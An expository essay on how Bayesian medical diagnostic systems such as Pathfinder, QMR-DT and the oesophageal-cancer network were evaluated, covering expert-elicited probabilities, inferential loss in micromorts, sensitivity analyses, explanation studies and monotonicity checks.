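*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compares Pathfinder 1, which used simple Bayes, with Pathfinder 2, a belief network with arcs between features. Some of these arcs represent competition for space, since one type of cell multiplying in a lymph node leaves less room for the others. Other arcs show when a feature is irrelevant. For example, the shape of the nuclei in small lymphoid cells is irrelevant if the node has no such cells. *Update on the Pathfinder Project*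 (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989) describes both kinds of arc.

Nathwani could not draw the whole network directly, so David Heckerman devised the similarity network, which let Nathwani work on two easily confused diseases at a time. For each pair, Nathwani drew a small network containing only the features that help tell the two apart. For two forms of Hodgkin's disease, three features were enough. A program then merged the small networks into one. Heckerman also let him group diseases in which a feature had the same probabilities, so that one set of numbers covered the whole group.

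| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the knowledge base | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities derived from the groupings | None | 61,118 |
| Probabilities supplied by Nathwani | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent defining features and diseases | 8 | 8 |
| Hours spent building the structure | None | 35 |
| Hours spent assessing probabilities | 40 | 39 |

The larger network needed fewer numbers from Nathwani than the simple one did, but an examiner also has to check how he grouped the diseases. If he put a disease in the wrong group, the program would copy the wrong numbers into its table, and reviewing only the 13,736 numbers he supplied might not reveal the mistake.

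These probabilities were judgments, unlike the frequencies the Leeds group counted. Some were as small as one in a million, and the team thought measuring them would take too much time and money. Other experts helped to define the terms. For example, four pathologists had to define "rare" for Sternberg-Reed cells, the large abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease. One said it meant one to five cells in four square centimetres of tissue, while another allowed up to ten. The four usually settled such differences by argument, and Nathwani decided when they couldn't.

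### Three ways to combine the same numbers

An early version of Pathfinder used a scoring method loosely based on Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for combining evidence. Nathwani tried it on real and imaginary cases and was satisfied with its accuracy. The team then switched the program to simple Bayes without telling him. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" He couldn't have been reacting to news of an improvement, but his earlier satisfaction had been a poor guide to how good the program was.

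In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), Heckerman repeated the comparison formally. A pathology resident examined 26 cases and recorded the features. Three methods each produced a list of diseases from the same features and stored probabilities, and Nathwani rated how well each list matched his beliefs, from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (perfect). Heckerman weighted the average ratings by how common each patient's disease was.

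| Method | Average rating | Same diagnosis as Nathwani's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 cases |
| Odds-likelihood method | 7.33 | 17 of 24 cases |
| Method based on Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.03 | 12 of 24 cases |

The third method had a serious fault. When a feature ruled out a disease, the method left that disease's score unchanged instead of reducing it to zero. It also counted the disease's prevalence again with every new feature.

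The odds-likelihood method closely resembles MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors and, like it, assumes that findings are independent among patients without the disease. As a result, it understates the difference in probability between diseases that both fit the findings well. Suppose three diseases are equally likely and a patient has twenty independent findings, each of which occurs in 80 per cent of patients with the first disease, 60 per cent with the second and 20 per cent with the third. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 99.7 per cent, while the odds-likelihood method gives it 51 per cent and the second disease 49 per cent.

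Nathwani nevertheless preferred the odds-likelihood result in five cases. Heckerman's explanation is that some findings in those cases depended on one another, so simple Bayes counted evidence twice and became overconfident. The odds-likelihood method double-counted too, but its underconfidence partly cancelled that error, so a program with two errors can give a better answer than a program with one.

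### When "never" was wrong

The table covers 24 cases because Heckerman dropped two of the original 26. In both cases, Nathwani had found the recorded features confusing, and simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method had given every disease a probability of zero. The Dempster–Shafer method could not fail this way because it never ruled out a disease. Dropping the two cases removed failures only from the two methods that scored best. Dempster–Shafer scored so badly that this cannot have changed the ranking, but a pathologist using simple Bayes would have received no diagnosis for either patient.

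If a program gives every disease a probability of zero, either it received a wrong feature or one of its stored zeros is wrong. Some of the zeros in Pathfinder 1 were wrong. Nathwani had said that clusters of epithelioid histiocytes, a type of immune cell, never occurred in most of the diseases. While evaluating the program, he saw small numbers of them where he hadn't expected any. He watched for them in his daily work over the next year, then gave better-informed probabilities for Pathfinder 2.

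*Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, a tutorial slide, reports that incorrect zero probabilities caused 10 per cent of cases to be misdiagnosed. Pathfinder's zeros came from an expert's confidence, while QMR-DT's false zero for men with primary aldosteronism came from rounded hospital statistics, but under Bayes' theorem no evidence can overcome either kind. Listing every zero and asking "have you really never seen this?" would have been an easy check on either program, but it would not have been enough for Pathfinder, because Nathwani had to see the clusters before he changed his mind.

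### Ratings and traced causes in 53 cases

To compare Pathfinder 1 and 2, the team took cases in sequence from a library of cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. They selected over 100 but had time for only the first 53. A community pathologist who had recently trained under Nathwani entered the features into both versions. She could see which further features each version suggested and could compare the tissue with a library of more than 4,000 images.

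In the first phase, Nathwani saw the features and the two lists of probabilities for each case, in random order and without knowing which version had produced each list. Pathfinder 1 averaged 7.99 out of 10 and Pathfinder 2 averaged 8.94, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007).

In the second phase, the researchers looked for the causes by examining every case in which the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. Pathfinder 2 was better in twelve of these cases and Pathfinder 1 in three.

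| What the researchers found | Cases |
|---|---|
| *Pathfinder 2 better* | |
| Nathwani gave better probabilities when he considered a feature together with related ones | 5 |
| Grouping diseases improved the probabilities | 4 |
| The recorded features depended on one another | 3 |
| Nathwani had learned more since building Pathfinder 1 | 2 |
| Pathfinder 2 divided a disease into subtypes | 1 |
| Some probabilities were better for unknown reasons | 2 |
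| *Pathfinder 1 better* | |
| Pathfinder 2 contained an inconsistency | 1 |
| Some probabilities were worse for unknown reasons | 2 |

Three of the twelve cases had more than one cause, so the upper part of the table adds up to 17.

The network's main theoretical advantage is that it avoids double counting, but this directly explained only three of the improvements. More often, the arcs helped by making the questions easier for Nathwani to answer. For Pathfinder 1, he had to say how often the large lymphoid cells in each disease had cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) of a certain colour. These cells can be of several kinds, so he had to average over the kinds in his head. For Pathfinder 2, he gave the probability of each kind of cell, then the probability of each colour for that kind, and the program did the averaging.

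Correct probabilities can produce a wrong conclusion, as the subtypes of necrotizing lymphadenitis show. This inflammation of the lymph nodes has two forms. One always shows necrosis and sometimes has many plasma cells (the cells that make antibodies). The other may lack necrosis but never has many plasma cells. A patient with no necrosis and many plasma cells can have neither form. Pathfinder 1 treated the two as one disease, in which necrosis is sometimes absent and plasma cells are sometimes abundant. Both statements are true, so a specialist checking each probability separately would have found no error. But multiplying the probabilities keeps the disease as a possible diagnosis for a patient who cannot have it.

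The inconsistency came from revising the network. Suppose the expert says that necrosis is always present in cat-scratch disease, a bacterial infection. He then doesn't need to say how often another feature occurs in that disease when necrosis is absent. If he later decides that necrosis can be absent, he has to fill that gap, and the software left it to him to remember. The team knew the risk and checked for it, but still made several such errors late in the work, one of which affected a test case. A program could have searched for these gaps, since each is an empty table row for a combination that the network allows.

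For the differences with unknown causes, the researchers could identify the probabilities responsible, but not why Nathwani had given different numbers for the two versions. At Leeds, an examiner who doubted a frequency could return to the patients' records and count again, but Pathfinder's numbers came from one man's judgment, which he had not written down. The researchers also started from cases where the ratings differed, so they could easily have missed any error that both versions shared.

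### Measuring a wrong diagnosis in micromorts

No one can judge from an extra point on a ten-point scale whether Pathfinder 2 was worth roughly 40 more hours of work. In the third phase, the researchers therefore estimated the harm each version's mistakes would do, measured in micromorts. One micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death.

Nathwani supplied the values by imagining himself as the patient. For a serious mistake, he imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease but a pathologist had diagnosed mononucleosis, and that he was offered a pill that would either cure him or kill him at once. He then said what risk of death would make him indifferent between taking the pill and staying as he was. For minor harms he named a price, which the team converted at 20 dollars per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death), the rate implied by what he would pay to avoid small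 risks of death. For example, if he would pay 100 dollars to avoid two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, that harm counted as 5 micromorts.

The researchers could then calculate the expected utility, or average value to the patient, of any diagnosis d:

EU(d) = sum over all diseases i of p(i) × u(i, d)

Here p(i) is the probability of disease i, and u(i, d) is the value of having disease i and receiving diagnosis d. The best diagnosis is the one with the highest expected utility. The program's inferential loss compares two diagnoses:

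inferential loss = EU(best diagnosis according to the standard) − EU(best diagnosis according to the program)

The program's own probabilities determine which diagnosis it would choose, but the standard's probabilities determine how much each choice is worth.

To illustrate this measure with invented losses, suppose that missing Hodgkin's disease carries a loss of 100,000 micromorts, treating mononucleosis as Hodgkin's carries a loss of 20,000, and a correct diagnosis carries none. The standard gives Hodgkin's a probability of 0.3 and mononucleosis 0.7.

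| Probability of Hodgkin's | Expected loss from diagnosing mononucleosis | Expected loss from diagnosing Hodgkin's | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the standard) | 30,000 | 14,000 | Hodgkin's |
| 0.2 (system A) | 20,000 | 16,000 | Hodgkin's |
| 0.1 (system B) | 10,000 | 18,000 | Mononucleosis |

System A's probability is wrong, but it leads to the same diagnosis as the standard, so its inferential loss is zero. System B would choose mononucleosis. Under the standard's probabilities, that choice has an expected loss of 30,000 micromorts instead of 14,000, so system B's inferential loss is 16,000. The decision changes at a probability of one in six, and any system above that threshold has zero inferential loss, even one that assigns 0.99. Inferential loss therefore shows whether errors in the probabilities change the diagnosis but reveals little about calibration.

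This explains why the measure can miss differences that an expert notices. In the earlier comparison of three methods, Nathwani rated simple Bayes more than a point above the odds-likelihood method, but the two had the same average loss, 831 micromorts. The Dempster–Shafer method had an average loss of 10,587 micromorts, or about a 1 per cent extra risk of death.

Across the 53 cases, the average inferential loss was 340 micromorts for Pathfinder 1 and 16 for Pathfinder 2. At 20 dollars per micromort, the researchers valued the improvement at about 6,000 dollars per patient. If the builders together earned 400 dollars an hour, the improvement would cover the cost of the extra work after three patients.

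The 6,000-dollar figure is much less certain than it looks. Pathfinder 1 led to the standard's diagnosis in 47 cases and Pathfinder 2 in 50, so both averages depend on a few failures. The reported average and standard deviation for Pathfinder 1 imply that a single patient accounted for about half to two thirds of its total loss. The p-value was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The price is also uncertain, because Nathwani's rate was 10 dollars per micromort in Heckerman's earlier study, and using that rate would halve the benefit.

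The values also depended on whose preferences they represented. As a specialist, Nathwani at first cared about distinctions that make no difference to treatment, and about embarrassment and lawsuits, so the researchers asked him to answer as if he were the patient. Real patients might still disagree with him, for example about how bad sterility would be after treatment for Hodgkin's disease. Heckerman and colleagues did not let Pathfinder recommend a diagnosis to its users, because the recommendation could change significantly with the patient's values. The third phase still scored the program on this choice of diagnosis.

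### What agreement with the builder can show

Nathwani had supplied the probabilities in both versions and the value of every outcome. He also rated the outputs. For each case, he looked at the features the community pathologist had entered and assigned a probability to each disease, and these probabilities were the standard for calculating inferential loss. The test therefore measured how closely Pathfinder reproduced his opinions. Heckerman and colleagues acknowledge this in passing when they explain "greater diagnostic accuracy" as greater agreement with the expert.

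The researchers had considered using each patient's true disease instead, and gave two reasons against it. The first is that a good judgment can turn out wrong. If the features suggest a 70 per cent chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 30 per cent chance of mononucleosis, a program that reports those probabilities should get a full score even when the patient has mononucleosis. They did not consider this a serious problem, because such cases average out over many patients.

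Their main reason was that a program's accuracy depends on who enters the features. An expert usually recognises the disease at a glance and then reports mostly the features that confirm it, so any reasonable program will get the answer right. A non-expert misreads or overlooks features, so even a perfect program may get it wrong. In a separate study that used the true disease as the standard, the non-expert's errors completely hid the difference between Pathfinder 1 and 2.

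This is a good argument for the standard they chose if the purpose is to compare two ways of combining the same features. But it undermines the estimate of 6,000 dollars per patient. Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis, and the researchers detected no advantage for Pathfinder 2 when they scored the programs on correct diagnoses, with features entered by the sort of pathologist the program was meant for.

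The comparison was only partly circular. Nathwani had given most of his probabilities one feature at a time, long before he judged these patients as a whole, so the network could have combined them badly. The test shows that it usually did not. The features also came from real tissue, which exposed his mistake about the histiocyte clusters. That mistake was extreme, because the program ruled out something he had just seen. If he had merely believed that a feature occurred in 5 per cent of patients when the true figure was 20 per cent, that belief could have influenced both the program and the standard, and the program would have scored well for sharing it.

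Heckerman and Nathwani go further and conclude that there is "strong evidence" that Pathfinder 2 is at least as accurate as the expert. They found no significant difference (p = 0.125) between the program's average loss of 16 micromorts and Nathwani's loss of zero. But Nathwani's loss was zero by definition because he was the standard, and failing to find a difference in 53 cases is weak evidence that none exists. As they point out, the test could never show the program doing better than Nathwani. It also could never show Nathwani making a mistake.

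Nathwani also had a commercial interest. In his memoir, *Heckerthoughts* (2023), Heckerman recalls that the first probabilistic version worked so well that he, Nathwani and Eric Horvitz started a company, Intellipath, to build similar programs for all types of tissue. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling the lymph-node program in 1988, and by 1992 about 200 pathologists were using the company's product. Hiding which version was which kept this interest from biasing the ratings towards Pathfinder 2 over Pathfinder 1, but could not prevent generous ratings for both. MYCIN's blinded evaluators, by contrast, all came from outside the project.

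Later accounts have made the standard sound more independent than it was. Koller states in *Medical Diagnosis*, a set of course slides, that the network agreed with an "expert panel" in 50 of 53 cases, but the panel consisted of Nathwani alone.

### Adding errors on purpose

Ng and Abramson tested Pathfinder against known diagnoses in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1990). The program ranked the correct disease first in 59 of 60 "classic" cases. They then added random errors to all the conditional probabilities at once and ran the cases again.

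| Typical size of the added error | Correct disease ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% |
| 0.025 | 78.0% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% |

Ng and Abramson concluded that Nathwani's probabilities were accurate and that refining them further would achieve little. The first score may be too high, though. Classic cases are probably easier than the difficult referrals in the other tests, and the team had already changed some probabilities after the program misdiagnosed several test cases. If any of those were among the 60, the program was tested on cases already used to correct it.

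Errors of half a percentage point in Pathfinder's probabilities caused a tenth of the cases to fail, whereas rounding all of MYCIN's certainty factors to the nearest 0.2 had not changed a single treatment. This is probably partly because Pathfinder relies on very small probabilities. An error of 0.005 hardly affects a probability of 0.4, but it makes one of 0.000001 about five thousand times too large, so a feature that should almost rule out a disease no longer does. An expert is unlikely to make errors of the same absolute size in large and small numbers, but an examiner should still spend more time on the zeros and near-zeros than on the probabilities in the middle of the range.

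Ng and Abramson present their work as evidence that outsiders can investigate a belief network because its format is transparent. Ng was not really an outsider, since Heckerman and colleagues list him as a member of the Pathfinder project. But the experiment needed only the network and a set of cases, so people outside the project could have done it too.

### Nineteen pathologists with and without the program

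Nathwani and his colleagues later tested whether Pathfinder helped the people it was built for. In *Evaluation of an Expert System on Lymph Node Pathology* (1997), they gave 19 pathologists slides from 30 patients. The standard for each case was the diagnosis two experts had agreed on. Ten pathologists diagnosed the first 15 slides with Pathfinder and nine diagnosed them without it, then the groups swapped for the other 15.

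| Share of diagnoses correct | First 15 slides | Second 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Group of ten | 35% with Pathfinder | 37% without |
| Group of nine | 27% without | 44% with Pathfinder |

Overall, the pathologists were right 40 per cent of the time with the program and 32 per cent without it (p = 0.02). The second group's rise from 27 to 44 per cent overstates the program's effect, because the first group also improved slightly on the second set of slides, even after losing the program. Comparing the groups on the same slides gives a gain of 8 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. The rest of the second group's improvement probably came from easier slides or from practice. The first group may also have kept some of what it learned from Pathfinder, in which case the true benefit is larger than 7 points.

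A gain of this size matters in a field where mistakes can be fatal. But the pathologists were still wrong in 60 per cent of cases with the program's help, while Pathfinder 2 had led to Nathwani's diagnosis in 94 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable because the slides and standards differed. Much of the gap probably arose because Nathwani and the program worked from the same list of features in the Pathfinder 2 test. If the community pathologist misread the tissue, both started from the same mistake and could still agree. In the 1997 trial, the experts judged the tissue itself, so a misread feature could lead to a wrong answer.

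The trial supports this explanation. Nathwani and colleagues found that Pathfinder was significantly better than the pathologists at drawing a logical diagnosis from a given set of features. Pathologists who had used it also recorded fewer combinations of features that fit no disease. In the 1988 comparison, cases in which every disease had a probability of zero were treated as failures and left out of the results. If the zeros are reliable, a pathologist can take the same output as a warning to look at the slide again.

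## Can people check a belief network by reading it?

Pathfinder's builders could trace errors to particular probabilities, but they knew where to look only because the program had given poor answers on real cases. To find such errors in advance, an examiner has to read the network and predict its conclusions about new patients. Researchers have tested how well people can do this and how much harm the errors they miss might do.

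### A surprising answer from three nodes

Someone can check every number in a network of three nodes and still not expect its answers. Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, use a small network in which a fire alarm has two possible causes, fire and tampering. The probability of fire is 1 per cent and that of tampering is 2 per cent. The table for the alarm has four rows:

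| Fire | Tampering | Probability that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01% |
| Yes | No | 99% |
| No | Yes | 85% |
| Yes | Yes | 50% |

No row looks obviously wrong. When the alarm sounds, the probability of fire rises from 1 to 37 per cent. If someone then discovers tampering, it drops to 0.6 per cent, lower than before the alarm sounded.

Explaining away accounts for most of the drop, because tampering is enough to explain the alarm. But in the earlier example of blood in the stool, the probability of cancer stayed above its starting value after the doctor learned of the diverticulitis. Here the probability of fire falls below its starting value, because a tampered alarm sounds less often in a fire than without one, so the alarm becomes evidence against fire once the examiner knows about the tampering.

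An examiner can find this reversal by comparing the bottom two rows. But the full table for a finding with ten causes has 5,120 pairs of rows that differ in only one cause, so few people would compare them all. The noisy-OR formula in QMR-DT rules out such reversals, because an extra cause can never make a finding less likely under that formula. That makes the network easier to check, but wrong wherever one disease suppresses a sign of another.

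### Explanations of a single answer

A program can do some of this work for the reader. It can remove each finding in turn, recalculate, and measure how much the conclusion changes. In the alarm example, removing the finding of tampering raises the probability of fire from 0.6 to 37 per cent, while removing the alarm raises it only to 1 per cent.

The program can then trace the arrows through which each finding has its effect. No arrow joins tampering to fire. Tampering affects the probability of fire only through the alarm, and only if somebody knows that the alarm sounded. A reader who saw only the strength of each finding might conclude that tampering prevents fires.

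Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, tested whether such explanations help. Their program, INSITE, lists the findings that support a conclusion and those that conflict with it, and shows the chains of reasoning that connect these findings to the conclusion. They used it to explain ALARM, a network of 37 nodes that interprets monitor readings during surgery.

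Six residents and seven medical students each assessed ten cases. They wrote down their diagnoses and what they would do next, consulted ALARM, and then wrote down both again. For half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE to explain ALARM's conclusions.

| Result after consulting the computer (65 assessments in each column) | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| User added a new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
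| User became more confident | 19 | 31 |
| User became less confident | 10 | 4 |
| User rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |

The explanations made users more accurate, mainly because fewer of them added wrong diagnoses after seeing ALARM's probabilities. An anaesthetist who had worked on neither program judged, from the actions users planned, that they also became more confident. A simpler measure of confidence, based on the type of action they chose, showed no significant difference.

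However, the researchers had selected cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first, to avoid misleading the participants. Anyone who simply believed the computer would therefore have scored well. The experiment can't show whether explanations help people notice a wrong answer or make them more willing to accept it. Suermondt and Cooper listed this among the questions for future study.

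The ratings of ALARM's model are somewhat encouraging. Users who saw explanations were more likely to call the model too simple, even though its diagnoses were right, which suggests that the explanations drew attention to what the network left out. But the p-value was 0.10, which the paper nevertheless calls significant. The tests also treated the 130 assessments as independent, although they came from only 13 people.

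Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) write in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* that people still have trouble understanding belief networks, despite the networks' reputation for transparency, and that current software does not make the reasoning clear. They designed verbal and visual additions to the standard display to guide users through common patterns of inference.

### How wrong the numbers can be

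If a network's diagnoses hardly depend on its exact probabilities, an examiner can spend less time checking those probabilities. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested this dependence in networks for liver and bile disease whose knowledge came from the INTERNIST-1 project. A companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996), describes the effects of adding random errors to the probabilities.

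They used three networks, the largest with four diseases and 245 nodes. They added noise by multiplying or dividing the odds of every link probability, every leak or every prior by a random factor. The typical factor was ten at the lowest noise level, which turns a probability of 80 per cent into about 98 or 29 per cent, and a thousand at the highest. They made 270 noisy networks and measured the average probability that each assigned to the truth, meaning the presence of each disease the patient had and the absence of the others.

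The average fell only modestly, and errors in the links did the most harm. Pradhan and colleagues also found a modest loss when patients had diseases outside the network. Replacing grades of severity with "present" or "absent" made no significant difference. Henrion and colleagues concluded that builders should worry much more about including the right diseases, findings and relationships than about precise numbers.

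The noise experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The researchers had too few real patients, so they generated their test cases from the full network. The network's relationships were therefore correct for the simulated patients, so the experiment could not show how much a wrong relationship would matter for real patients.

The average can also hide large errors. Henrion and colleagues compare two imaginary programs on patients, 70 per cent of whom have a disease. Program A gives every patient a probability of 70 per cent. Program B gives a random half 100 per cent and the other half 40 per cent. Both programs have an average score of 0.58 (the paper misprints the sum as 0.56), so the researchers argue that this kind of noise does not matter.

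A doctor who acts on the more probable answer would be right for 70 per cent of patients with program A, but only 50 per cent with program B. The paper calls B well calibrated because its probabilities average 70 per cent. By the usual definition it is not, because only 70 per cent of the patients it gives a 100 per cent probability of disease have the disease. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy network can score better on their measure by departing from the correct probabilities. Their averages therefore don't show how many individual cases went badly wrong.

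### One number and one patient at a time

A group at Utrecht University looked at individual patients, using a network that predicts the stage of oesophageal cancer. Two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute supplied its probabilities, because the hospital had too few patients to estimate them from counts and published studies rarely gave the right figures. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a study that reports how many patients with this cancer smoke, whereas the network needs the probability that a smoker will develop it.

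*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes how getting the numbers from the specialists was also difficult. When the specialists marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks to look neat. They also found it almost impossible to imagine a hundred patients with the same rare kind of tumour. The researchers then wrote each question in plain language beside a scale marked with both numbers and words, and the specialists answered 150 to 200 questions an hour.

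The words alone would have misled a reader. "Improbable" was near 15 per cent on the scale, but the specialists took it to mean 5 per cent or less, because oncologists avoid telling patients that something is impossible.

The specialists sometimes gave a trend instead of separate numbers, such as that ulcerating tumours were 10 per cent worse than polypoid (protruding) ones in how deeply they had grown. The researchers therefore moved 10 per cent of the patients at each depth to the next one. If the probabilities of the four depths were 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent for polypoid tumours, they became 36, 31, 21 and 12 per cent for ulcerating ones. The new figures all rest on a single rough judgment, although they look precise.

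In a first test, the network's most probable stage matched the recorded one in 94 of 155 patients (61 per cent). A later version was right for 85 per cent of 156 patients. Both tests used records from the same institute, so some of the improvement may come from corrections prompted by the earlier cases. The network can also reach the correct stage through wrong intermediate conclusions, so *On the Evaluation of Probabilistic Networks*, by van der Gaag and Renooij, proposed testing those conclusions as well.

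*Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2001) reports the effect of varying each of the network's 932 probabilities separately. With no patient's findings entered, 206 of these numbers affected the probabilities of the stages. With a patient's findings entered, as many as 826 did, and the influential numbers differed from patient to patient.

An examiner can't recognise the important numbers by eye, as two of these show. Both are 5 per cent. One is the probability that a CT scan shows cancer in the lungs when there is none there, and the other is the same probability for the middle of the chest. For one patient, the lung figure could take any value from 0 to 100 per cent without changing the most probable stage. For another patient, lowering the chest figure from 5 to 4.8 per cent changed it. The specialists had rounded most of their answers to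 the nearest 5 per cent, so an error of 0.2 percentage points was likely.

The slopes that van der Gaag and Renooij report imply that the probabilities of the two leading stages differed by at most about half a percentage point. A doctor who saw both probabilities would recognise a near tie, but one who saw only the top stage might choose a different treatment because of a rounding error.

Chan and Darwiche proved that if an examiner changes one probability of a two-valued variable, the odds of any conclusion change by at most the same factor as the odds of that probability. The table shows this limit for three changes of one percentage point each.

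| Change to one stored probability | Largest possible factor | A conclusion at 50% can rise to | A conclusion at 90% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 51% | 1.04 | 51% | 90.4% |
| From 1% to 2% | 2.02 | 67% | 94.8% |
| From 0.01% to 1.01% | 102 | 99% | 99.9% |

Very small probabilities therefore deserve the most attention, especially when the conclusion is uncertain. This helps explain why the experiments disagreed. In the liver networks, a patient's complete findings usually left little doubt about the diagnosis, so errors were unlikely to change it. The liver researchers also multiplied the odds by a factor, while Ng and Abramson added errors directly to Pathfinder's probabilities, which distorts the smallest ones most.

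Sensitivity also varies between networks. In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems and found some more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

Chan and Darwiche argue that specialists can't easily find the influential numbers by looking at a large network, so they wrote a program, SamIam, to search for them. In the full version of the alarm network, the probability of fire was 25 per cent when there was smoke but no report of people leaving the building. Chan and Darwiche thought it should be at least 50. SamIam found five numbers that could each be changed to produce this result, but only two of the changes were believable. One raised the prior probability of fire from 1 to 3 per cent, and the other reduced the probability of smoke without fire from 1 to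 0.3 per cent. Someone who knows about fires has to choose between them.

### The same numbers in three structures

Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, kept QMR-DT's probabilities but changed the assumptions for combining them. They used 20 difficult published cases with diagnoses established at autopsy. Eleven of the patients had more than one disease, unlike the patients in the earlier evaluation of QMR-DT.

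The study compared the noisy-OR network with simple Bayes, which assumes exactly one disease, and with a model that considers each disease separately, as MYCIN's formula does. For one patient with four diseases, the noisy-OR network gave five diseases a probability above 50 per cent. The model that considers each disease separately put 43 of the 50 leading diseases above 50 per cent, and simple Bayes put none above it.

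An examiner who knew the assumptions could have predicted the direction of these errors. Simple Bayes has to divide 100 per cent probability among all the diseases, so it gives each one too little when a patient has several. The separate model has no explaining away, so the same finding can count fully towards many diseases. Heckerman and Shwe understood this, but the size of the differences still surprised them.

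The noisy-OR network agreed best with the autopsies overall, although the researchers judged this from charts and gave no accuracy score. In three patients who each had a single disease, it ranked that disease 74th, 116th and 212th. Some of these patients may have had findings that pointed to another disease, which could make a low rank reasonable. Either way, the network's structure was better than the alternatives but not good enough to rely on.

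### Searching for broken expectations

An examiner can also state a property that the network should have and search for exceptions. Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2004), in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, did this with the oesophageal cancer network. Specialists expect that a worse test result will never make the earlier stages more probable. For a milder result e, a worse result e′ and every stage s, this means:

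P(stage s or earlier | e′) ≤ P(stage s or earlier | e)

Twenty-one findings with two values each have about two million combinations, and the researchers proved that checking this property is intractable in general. They therefore used a shortcut that labels each arrow in the network. An arrow gets a plus if a higher value at one end always makes higher values at the other end more likely, a minus if it always makes them less likely, and a question mark if the direction depends on something else. The arrow from fire to alarm would get a question mark, because tampering reverses its effect.

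The program then combines the signs along the paths from a finding to the cancer's stage. If the combined sign is a plus, the expectation must hold, while a question mark means it may or may not. The researchers ran this check on a simplified version of the network in which every variable had two values. It confirmed the expectation for 19 of the 21 findings that had a natural order from mild to severe. They examined the other two more closely and found that the network did break the expectation.

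This explained why the network had predicted the wrong stage for one group of patients. Testing the network on hospital records had already revealed those errors. But the check used no patient records, so it could have exposed the fault before the test.

Specialists can help to decide whether an exception is a fault. Van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen (2008), in *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts*, developed a method for this and applied it to a network for detecting classical swine fever. Five signs of illness, each present or absent, give 32 combinations and 80 pairs of combinations that differ by one sign. The network gave a pig with abnormal faeces and bleeding in the skin a 0.1 per cent probability of infection, and adding fever raised it to 1.7 per cent, as expected.

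Where an extra sign lowered the probability of infection, the researchers described the two pigs in ordinary veterinary language to two veterinarians from outside the project. The interviews confirmed that the network was at fault. It is much easier for a veterinarian to judge which of two pigs is more likely to be infected than whether a stored probability should be 15 or 20 per cent. Because the judges were outsiders, this check was also more independent than Pathfinder's evaluation.

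Newer methods automate more of the search. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) translates the network into logical constraints, then adds the claim that a prediction changes direction as one finding increases. If the constraints contradict each other, the prediction never changes direction, as expected. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample. Such searches are worth running even on well-built networks, since *Provisional Propagation for Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks* warns that violations can occur despite careful engineering.

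### What changes as a network grows

Reading works best for finding faults that lie in one place, such as an arrow that points the wrong way, a probability wrongly set to zero or one that a specialist would dispute. Reading time grows roughly in proportion to the number of probabilities. The cancer specialists answered questions at a pace of 150 an hour. At that pace, someone could review the oesophageal network in about six hours, but QMR-DT's roughly 45,000 links, leaks and priors would take about 300 hours.

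The number of possible patients grows much faster, because each additional two-valued finding doubles it. For QMR-DT's 4,040 findings, the number has more than 1,200 digits. Test cases can cover only a tiny fraction of these patients, yet some faults appear only when particular findings occur together. Each of Pathfinder's probabilities for necrotizing lymphadenitis was correct, but together they allowed a diagnosis that the patient could not have.

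Automatic searches can cover far more combinations than a person can, but they find only the kinds of fault that somebody has thought to describe. QMR-DT had no arrow from oral contraceptives to thyroid hormone. A search for false zeros or broken expectations would probably have missed this omission, which the researchers noticed only because of a test case.

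## Diagnostic programs in doctors' hands, and why they were little used

How much a diagnostic program helps or harms patients depends partly on whether the doctor notices its good suggestions and ignores its bad ones. By the early 1990s, companies were selling programs that covered most of internal medicine, and researchers could study how using them affected doctors' diagnoses. The diagnoses improved a little, but few doctors used the programs in their daily work.

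### Four programs on 105 hard cases

A test published in 1994 compared four commercial diagnostic programs. Iliad and Meditel used Bayes' theorem, while QMR and DXplain used scores for how strongly each finding suggests each disease. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 real, hard-to-diagnose cases. The researchers entered each case into each program, using the vocabulary its developer supplied, and compared the program's list of diseases with the experts' list.

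The correct diagnosis appeared on the list in 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the program. No program did best on every measure, so the test did not settle whether probabilities work better than scores. On average, only 19 to 37 per cent of a program's suggestions were relevant, so a doctor reading a list of 20 diseases would find about four to seven worth considering. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed as reasonable.

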